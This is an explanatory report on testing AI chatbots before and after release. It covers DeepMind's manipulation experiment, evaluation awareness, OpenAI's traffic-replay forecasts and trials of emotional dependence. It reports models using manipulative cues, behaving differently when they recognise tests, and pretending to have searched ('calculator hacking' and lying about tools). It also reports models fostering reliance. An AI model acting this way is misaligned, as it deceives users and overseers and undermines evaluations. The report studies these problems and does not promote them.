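| Treatment and patients | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Old treatment, ordinary patients | 40% | 40% |
| New treatment, ordinary patients | 60% | 60% |
| Old treatment, with second drug | 20% | 80% |
| New treatment, with second drug | 80% | 40% |

Both systems choose the new treatment for ordinary patients, so no test on those patients can distinguish the systems. With the second drug, system A still chooses the new treatment but system B switches to the old one. Their predictions match for the 40% of patients who already had the relevant blood pressure, but differ on what would happen to the other 60% if a drug changed their blood pressure. The tests provide no evidence about the effect of that change.

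For a simple case like this, the paper's bound has a short form. Let $p$ be the share of test patients who already have the relevant blood pressure, and $g$ the new treatment's advantage among them. The advantage $\Delta$ that the system expects when everyone has that blood pressure satisfies

$$pg-(1-p) \le \Delta \le pg+(1-p)$$

Here $p = 0.4$. Among those patients, the new treatment always works and the old one works half the time, so $g = 0.5$. The expected advantage could therefore be from −0.4 to 0.8, and the developers can't rule out either choice. To rule out the old treatment, they would need $pg > 1-p$. Since $g$ can't exceed 1, this requires more than half of the test patients to have had the relevant blood pressure, so watching more patients of the same kind would not help.

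Bellot and colleagues prove that a system's past behaviour does not rule out any future behaviour if developers know only that something will change, and not how. Observing the system in several relevant environments or knowing the causal structure can narrow the range of possible behaviours. This supports testing a chatbot in emotional conversations as well as ordinary ones.

The theorem concerns what an observer can prove from a system's behaviour alone, allowing for every world model that fits. A behaviour may be possible in theory and still be very unlikely. Foreseeability requires only a good reason to expect a kind of behaviour, which is a lower standard than proof, so the theorem doesn't show that a developer can't foresee the behaviour.

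The bounds also leave out other evidence that developers often have. Training data can reveal what a system has learned to value, and the system's internals may help show which world model it uses. Wang and colleagues detected a change inside GPT-4o while its test score was still zero. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict its answers afterwards. The theorem fits an outside auditor who can only chat with the finished model much better than it fits the developer who trained it.

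## How context changes behaviour: tests of manipulation

A system's behaviour in one setting can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Whether an attempt at manipulation works also depends on the person it targets. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment on both problems, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

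Akbulut and colleagues define harmful manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, unlike rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments the person can weigh. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it undermines their ability to decide for themselves, and it may also leave them worse off if it succeeds. (EU rules mostly define harmful manipulation by its outcome.) The researchers therefore measured both the model's propensity to use manipulative cues and its efficacy at changing people's beliefs and actions.

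### The experiment

Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the study, they rated a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- The instructed group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, which was to win them over to one side, and orders to use specific manipulative cues.
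- The goal-only group chatted with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no orders to use cues. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The card group used no AI and read a set of static cards that favoured one side.

Each chat lasted for at least five exchanges. For the public policy studies, another language model judged whether each reply contained any of eight cues:

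- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning a group of outsiders
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again. Those who had started out opposed to the side that the model or cards promoted counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who had started out neutral or in favour counted as having strengthened their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 60 had to reach at least 80.

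People can change a rating without meaning much by it, so participants also faced choices that seemed to have real consequences. They could sign a petition or ask to see a financial or health adviser. They could also give part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra $1 on their chosen investments, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements did not exist.

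### Results by subject and country

The instructed model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies about public policy. The goal-only model, which was not asked to manipulate, did so in 8.8%. These are shares of replies, so the share of people who encountered a cue was probably higher. If cues occurred independently, 37% of goal-only conversations with five replies would contain at least one ($1 - 0.912^5 \approx 0.37$). The true figure would be lower if cues cluster in certain conversations, as they may well do.

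The researchers measured efficacy by comparing each chat group with the card group using odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who experience it divided by the share who don't. In finance, 35% of eligible people in the card group flipped, compared with 65% in the instructed group. That gives odds of 0.54 and 1.87, and an odds ratio of 3.44. A ratio of 1 means the model and the cards were equally effective. Figures in bold indicate a significant difference from the card group.

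| Outcome | Model | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Instructed | **1.46** | **4.76** | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | **1.39** | **3.53** | **0.73** |
| Belief flipped | Instructed | **2.10** | **3.44** | **1.42** |
| | Goal only | **1.83** | **3.05** | 0.79 |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Instructed | **1.34** | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | **1.25** | 1.16 | 1.05 |
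| Committed money | Instructed | 1.25 | **1.52** | 1.16 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | **1.38** | 1.02 |

The model outperformed the cards by a wide margin in finance and a smaller one in public policy. In health it barely outperformed them, and the goal-only model was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. Participants' actions changed less than their opinions. In finance, 62% of the instructed group staked their extra money, compared with 52% of the card group.

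The results differ between subjects partly because the cards were more persuasive in some subjects than in others. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of eligible people in health but only 17% in finance. The instructed model managed 59% in health and 49% in finance, so it looks strongest by odds ratio in finance, where it strengthened the fewest beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the health cards, which they presented as reviews from focus groups, may have been unusually appealing. They also think the model's safety training on health may have made it duller to talk to. Participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable in health than in the other subjects. A developer who had tested only health would have concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was hardly more persuasive than the cards.

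Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, they were more likely to take action and commit money, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Participants in the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in 5 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's full table.

The researchers pooled the conditions when comparing countries, instead of comparing each country's chat groups with its own card group. The policies and funds also differed from country to country. The results therefore show that people in India responded differently to the exercise as a whole, but not necessarily that they were easier or harder for the model to manipulate. They are still a good reason not to assume that test results from one country hold in another.

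### Why more cues did not reliably bring more success

In public policy, where the researchers counted cues, the instructed model used them more than three times as often as the goal-only model but achieved about the same results. Beliefs strengthened for 56% of eligible people with the instructed model and 55% with the goal-only model, and 15% of each group donated. The largest gap was in flipped beliefs, at 49% and 46%. None of the four differences was significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. For flipped beliefs, the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage for the instructed model to an advantage of nearly ten percentage points.

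One likely reason is that the goal-only model could also persuade people with facts and arguments. The efficacy measures count every change of mind, whether from manipulation or a good explanation. If ordinary argument had already won over most of the people who were open to persuasion, extra pressure would have changed few more minds.

Another is that some cues may backfire. When Akbulut and colleagues compared individual conversations, they found that people were less likely to move towards the model's side if it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to do so if it had maligned outsiders or made them doubt the information around them. Suppose that cue $i$ appears in a share $q_i$ of conversations and changes the chance of success by $e_i$. If the effects simply add up, the total effect of the cues is

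$$\sum_i q_i e_i$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that appeals to fear appear in 20% of conversations and lower the chance of success by 5 percentage points, while maligning appears in 10% and raises it by 10. The total effect is $0.2 \times (-5) + 0.1 \times 10 = 0$. A model that used both cues twice as often would score twice as high on a propensity test but be no more effective. The test measures how often each cue appears ($q_i$), but measuring each cue's effect on success ($e_i$) requires data from people.

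The correlations are weak evidence of causation. The researchers didn't correct them for multiple comparisons, and a model may appeal to fear or guilt because the person is already resisting. In that case, the resistance would explain both the appeal and its failure.

Manipulation may still make a difference. In health, 55% of eligible people flipped after talking to the instructed model and 41% after the goal-only model, a clearly significant gap. In finance, the instructed model was also significantly better at strengthening beliefs. Nobody counted cues in health or finance, so the extra success might come from the cues or from some other effect of the instructions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, which seems about right.

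A release rule that limits only propensity would therefore restrict a model's behaviour without reliably limiting its effects on people. If a developer allowed manipulative cues in at most 10% of replies, the goal-only model would pass and the instructed one would fail, though they had much the same effect on people's views of public policy. The limit could still be worth having, because manipulation is objectionable in itself and a developer can count cues before release without putting anyone at risk. But a developer who wants to justify the limit by the harm it prevents needs experiments with people.

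A trigger based on efficacy alone, which is closer to DeepMind's own manipulation threshold, could instead penalise a model for explaining an investment clearly. To tell whether a persuasive model is manipulative, a developer also needs to know how often it uses manipulative cues.

Like other measured propensities, the cue rate depends on the model's instructions. In both chat groups, the instructions included a hidden goal that an ordinary chatbot would not have. The test closest to ordinary use was a set of simulated conversations in which the researchers told the model only to help the user reach a decision. The model used cues in 1.9% of those replies.

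### How far the results reach

The study tested one model, in text, with paid participants who had a few dollars at stake. In the public policy studies, participants could not leave the browser window to check the model's claims, as a sceptical user at home could. Each person had one conversation, on a subject the researchers chose. Akbulut and colleagues suggest studying mental health, companionship and romance in later work, and these are the settings where emotional dependence is most likely to develop.

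The cue rates also depend on the judge, which was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% accurate on difficult ones, mainly replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Human experts agreed with the judge more than with laypeople, but both levels of agreement were low (0.15 and −0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Neither 8.8% nor 30.3% is a precise figure, but the difference between them is large enough to remain despite considerable error.

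A smaller trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), compared a neutral chatbot with two manipulative ones among 233 people making financial and emotional decisions. The share of people who noticed signs of influence differed significantly between the chatbots in financial decisions (p = 0.001) but not in emotional ones (p = 0.41). The groups were small, so the trial could have missed a real difference. But if people are worse at spotting manipulation when the subject is personal, a developer can't rely on their complaints as a warning.

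### When a model can recognise a test

DeepMind's participants were real people, but most propensity tests consist of written scenarios, which models can often identify as tests, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC, the ranking measure used earlier, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted.

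Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its answers, and another in which they made a model refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model. A high detection score is therefore a reason to doubt a test result, but it doesn't show how wrong the result is.

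Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out which conclusions survive this doubt. Let $P_T$ be the rate of a behaviour in tests and $P_D$ its rate in use. The evaluation differential is

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

In their example, a test finds scheming in 5% of cases and the limit for safe use is 10%, so the model appears to pass. If other evidence shows that the behaviour is 20 percentage points less common in tests than in use, then $ED = -0.20$ and the rate in use is $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$, or 25%, which is far over the limit. Running the same test more often would make the 5% estimate more precise but would not correct for the difference between tests and use.

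If a test shows that a model can do something, the model can do it, whether or not it recognised the test. But if it did recognise the test, a claim about how often it does something is less certain, and a claim that it stays below some limit may be false. Capability triggers therefore have an advantage when the result is positive. A propensity trigger nearly always depends on the less reliable claims, because the developer wants to know whether a rate is low enough.

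A propensity test can still support a firm conclusion if its conditions make the behaviour more likely than ordinary use does, because the test rate is then an upper limit on the rate in ordinary use. DeepMind's 8.8% might be an upper limit for ordinary conversations about policy, since the model in the test had a hidden goal to pursue. It would not be an upper limit for an app whose operator gave the model stronger instructions than the test did.

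A model can also behave differently in testing and in use without recognising that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work on sycophancy by the UK AI Security Institute, in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question. A test written entirely in questions could therefore give a badly wrong picture of how a chatbot responds to people who state their beliefs.

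Developers can make tests realistic for flattery, at least, because it arises in everyday conversations that a test can copy, such as when someone shares a poem or complains about their sister. The institute's own *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that it may be unavoidable for models to sometimes recognise they are being tested when a risk arises only in high-stakes tasks that they probably don't yet perform in real life.

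### Simulated users and finished products

A simulated conversation also needs a simulated user, and developers often use another language model for this role. Simulating users more than doubled the cue rates in DeepMind's study. The instructed model used cues in 64.5% of replies to simulated users and 30.3% of replies to real ones. For the goal-only model, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%. The researchers think the simulated users probably behaved differently from the real ones.

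In other work, simulated users made models look better than they were. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing users. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and rarely showed realistic frustration, so the AI agents serving them succeeded more often than they did with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on retail tasks with participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

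Both studies concern practical tasks, and neither measured flattery or manipulation. But a simulated user who is never hurt, stubborn or confused seems a poor stand-in for someone in distress. Because the error can go in either direction, a standard safety margin can't fix it, and a developer has to compare at least some simulated conversations with real ones.

Even a perfect test of a model can miss how the product behaves, because companies add system prompts, memory and tools, and change them after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, whose method of simulating deployment came up earlier, tracked weekly rates of bad behaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical category of bad behaviour, the rate varied more during the life of a single model than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and changes in how people used ChatGPT may each explain part of this variation.

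### Tests built from real traffic

OpenAI's method replays past conversations with a new model, which avoids both artificial scenarios and simulated users. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll proposed it in December 2025.

The 2026 study of the method used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 releases and compared the method's forecasts with what happened after release. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out tests, it flagged 5.1% of the replayed conversations, almost the same as the 5.4% it flagged in genuine traffic, but at least 98.9% of every set of traditional tests.

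Li and colleagues found that this realism is limited, because how much a conversation looks like a test depends partly on which model wrote the earlier replies. The effect remained even when they rewrote up to nine of the final messages. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

The forecasts were good at predicting the direction of large changes. When the rate of a type of banned content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, they were correct in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were correct in 7. With smaller changes included, the forecasts were correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

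For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also tried a forecast that took much less work, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Their own method was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, where a developer most needs a warning. The table shows some of the method's successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

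| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they expect to be able to fix. They also found, in a retrospective check, that the method would have uncovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

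The most troubling result is for emotional reliance, where the method predicted a slight fall but the rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level. A developer who relied on the forecast would have had no reason to delay the release or add safeguards. This is direct evidence that a realistic test can miss a large increase in this kind of harm, though one category in one release doesn't show that the method always fails on reliance. The 20 categories did not include sycophancy or manipulation as such, so the study provides no forecasts for either.

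The method also replays only a single reply, so it may miss how a user and a model influence each other over a long conversation, although early experiments with several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. It needs past traffic from a similar product, which the maker of a new companion app won't have. It counts what the model does but doesn't measure the effect on people. DeepMind's experiment did measure effects on people, but in situations the researchers had set up, so it can't show how often those situations arise.

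OpenAI notes that laboratories usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers, so the company whose release is in question holds the best evidence. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, and good enough to help a regulator decide which questions to ask a developer, but not good enough to overrule the developer's own figures.

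## Why emotional dependence is hard to detect before release

OpenAI replayed old conversations to forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, but failed to predict a large rise in emotional reliance. A better simulation might fix that error, but dependence would still be hard to detect. Severe dependence is rare, so even a large test may not contain a single case. It also takes weeks to develop, so a test that finishes in an afternoon can't contain one, however many conversations it includes.

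### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent test conversations and finds no harmful case. If each conversation has a probability $p$ of producing one, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

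$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of $n$ conversations finds no cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate is $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 conversations with no cases, the bound is 0.03%. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each of them has one conversation a week of the kind tested, a rate of 0.03% means 360,000 people a week. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million conversations with no cases, and would still allow 1,200 cases a week.

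These bounds are optimistic for a chatbot. If only 2% of the 10,000 conversations are emotional, as in the earlier example, the developer has tested 200 of them, and the bound for emotional conversations is 1.5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, notes that the rule applies to subgroups like this. The judge may also miss cases, and if it catches only half of them, the bound doubles. And if testers wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, the conversations aren't fully independent. In the worst case they amount to 100 tests, with a bound of 3%.

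Drug trials have the same difficulty with side effects. When a study reports that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients took the drug and for how long. The formula doesn't account for duration. If a four-week trial of 2,000 people found no severe cases, the upper bound on the rate of severe cases would be 0.15%, or 1.8 million people among 1.2 billion, but it would apply only to the first four weeks.

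### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

When a test finds no harmful replies, testers can learn more by sampling many replies to each prompt. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "My sister thinks I talk to you too much." One reply will probably be harmless, but 10,000 replies might include ten that urge the user to stop seeing the sister. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the share of harmful replies, 0.1% in this example, the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

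They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of prompts scoring above $\psi$, falls roughly along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

The researchers fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Among $n$ prompts, the top score should be about the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ and solving gives the forecast:

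$$\psi_{\text{top}}(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst prompt. As an invented example, suppose the fitted line puts the worst of 100 prompts at 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 at 0.1%. The line then gives these forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
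| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no bad responses. The forecast is that wider use will include prompts to which the model responds badly at least one time in fifty.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. The new method also worked fairly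 well on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, where the danger came from unusual system prompts instead of hostile users.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and real-use prompts come from the same distribution. The researchers suggest building tests from past usage or a small beta test, but acknowledge that a beta test doesn't capture later changes in use. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, which is plausible but hard to check.

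The method has a more basic limit for dependence, because it needs a behaviour that a judge can recognise in a single reply. It could forecast how often a chatbot will tell somebody to drop a friend, but not whether the person will do it or how they will feel about the chatbot a month later. Finding that out means following people over time.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before it began a joint study with MIT, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In the study's main trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They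 measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported several differences between the groups, including less dependence among people who used voice. But that analysis controlled for daily usage, which the type of chatbot affected. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, whichever group they were in.

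The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier on average. The groups also differed less than the design suggests, because average use was about five minutes a day and every group used versions of the same model.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the model's behaviour much more. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that made it more relationship-seeking, meaning warmer, more personal and readier to claim feelings and experiences. They added or subtracted this pattern at different strengths to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal ($\lambda = -1$) to intensely relationship-seeking ($\lambda = +1$).

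They then assigned a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned people either emotional or political topics, and gave some a model that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

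| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| The same wish, a month after a single session | +1.3 points (not significant) |
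| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A one-session test would have shown that people found the warmer model much more engaging, but it would have missed the increased desire for AI companionship. Over the month, the warmer model lost much of its appeal, while people's sadness at the end of their conversations grew, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

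Kirk and colleagues focused mainly on people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependence is forming. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. A relationship-seeking model added one such person for every 23 people exposed, or one for every 11 when combined with emotional conversations. These people were not clinically dependent, and the researchers used a one-sided test ($p = 0.025$ for the first figure), so the exact ratios should be read with some caution.

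Attachment peaked at a moderate intensity ($\lambda = 0.5$) and was lower at the maximum, which people seemed to find off-putting. A developer who tested only an extreme version might conclude that warmth puts people off. Memory mostly had little effect, though it might seem an obvious risk.

### Newer trials and their null results

Trials reported in 2026 also provide little evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness over weeks, but their results differ on whether chatbots make it worse. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial of 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each chatted daily with a supportive AI friend, texted a randomly chosen student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot was no better than the journal.

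*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a three-week trial with 183 people that compared an AI companion with word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which does not fit the assumption that AI companions are naturally addictive.

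Larger experiments point towards harm. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment by the research network CESifo with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), loneliness fell more among people assigned to give up AI for two weeks than in a control group ($\beta = -0.099$, $p = 0.028$). Their satisfaction with their social lives also rose, but not significantly ($p = 0.053$). However, participants in such a trial know they have given something up and may expect to feel better for it.

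*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to attached users, cites contrary evidence from two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

An average effect near zero doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people. Suppose a chatbot lowers the emotional health of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and leaves everybody else unchanged. Average emotional health falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05, so a month-long trial with 2,000 people could easily miss a drop that small. To detect the harm to those 2%, researchers would have to know in advance who was vulnerable and study them separately, or recruit far more people.

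### Lonely users, heavy users and the model

Heavy users do worse in most of these studies, but this could happen even if the chatbot had no effect. Suppose 10% of new users are lonely, and 20% of lonely people become heavy users, compared with 2% of everyone else. Suppose also that 30% of lonely people and 5% of others will feel worse in a month, however much they use the chatbot. Then 18% of heavy users will feel worse, compared with 7% of light users. Someone looking only at usage and mood would think the chatbot had more than doubled the risk.

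Longer studies are especially prone to this problem, because researchers can't easily assign people to use a companion app for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey. Later use was associated with less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. Earlier use had no direct association with later well-being once the researchers accounted for later use.

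This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company. But the researchers measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to a chatbot as a result. Also, 63% of the original participants didn't return, so the results may not apply to them.

In the study, 331 people were still using chatbots after a year. Over that year, the number of them who described their relationship with the chatbot as including companionship rose from 173 to 217. The share of emotional conversations can therefore grow without new users.

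Random assignment can separate these influences if researchers randomise the one they want to measure. Randomly assigning people to give up AI for two weeks tests only the effect of using AI. Kirk and colleagues randomised the model's manner and the topic separately, so they could estimate both effects. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a relationship-seeking model did. Although its effect was smaller, the model's manner is something the developer controls.

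These trials suggest that a model's manner can noticeably increase attachment in ordinary adults within a month. The evidence that it damages their health in that time is much weaker, and it is unknown how much the model contributes to poor outcomes among heavy users. But a developer deciding whether to release a model knows that some lonely people will use it heavily. If the model makes things worse for them in particular, that harm is real even though they were already lonely.

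### What companies have found in real use

After release, a developer can look for rare cases among all its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain three such messages on average, and 5% of such samples would contain none.

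Rates this low are hard to measure. OpenAI notes that even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones, and that its own detection has the same weakness. A detector that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 667 would produce a rate of 0.15% even if no user was attached. One that missed half the true cases would produce half the real number. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The clinicians it asked to judge replies in sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Users who show heightened attachment also aren't necessarily dependent, since some of them may have full social lives.

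Anthropic used a different unit, the conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment, meaning that an AI leads people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own or to actions that go against their values. Claude Opus 4.5 also rated the user's attachment, dependence and vulnerability from none to severe. Anthropic reports severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, severe reliance or dependency in 1 in 2,500 and severe vulnerability in 1 in 300. Severe dependency meant that the user seemed unable to function without the AI.

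In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is good for a broad picture but less reassuring for severe cases, because moderate dependency was about five times as common as severe dependency. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, about half of the cases it rated severe would be errors.

The rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week. If the conversations showing severe dependency are scattered at random, about 0.8% of users have at least one in a given week. If they all come from people who show it in every conversation, only 0.04% of users are affected, but much more seriously. Anthropic's study examined conversations separately, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

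In the study, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more thumbs-up ratings than average, so a developer monitoring a release can't count on complaints to reveal the problem. Ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted on the AI's advice in ways that went against their values, and many of those users expressed regret. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favorably.

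In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose most sharply around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, then gradually for months. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed people's behaviour, different people had started sending feedback, or users had become more open about personal matters. The same difficulty arises with heavy users, because monitoring without a comparison group can detect a growing problem but usually can't identify the cause.

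Current safeguards are also poorly suited to harm that builds up gradually. Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. OpenAI has begun using summaries of safety-relevant context from earlier conversations. It says recognising risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge. So far, this work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not dependence.

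### Releasing a model in stages

A staged release provides the missing comparison group. The developer gives the new model to a random share of users, keeps the rest on the old one and compares them before going further. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of attachment with the old model and the developer wants to detect a rise to 0.18%. For an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

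$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. Here that comes to about 287,000 in each group. A doubling of the rate, to 0.3%, would need only about 16,000. No laboratory trial of dependence has come close to the larger number, but for ChatGPT it is less than 0.03% of weekly users.

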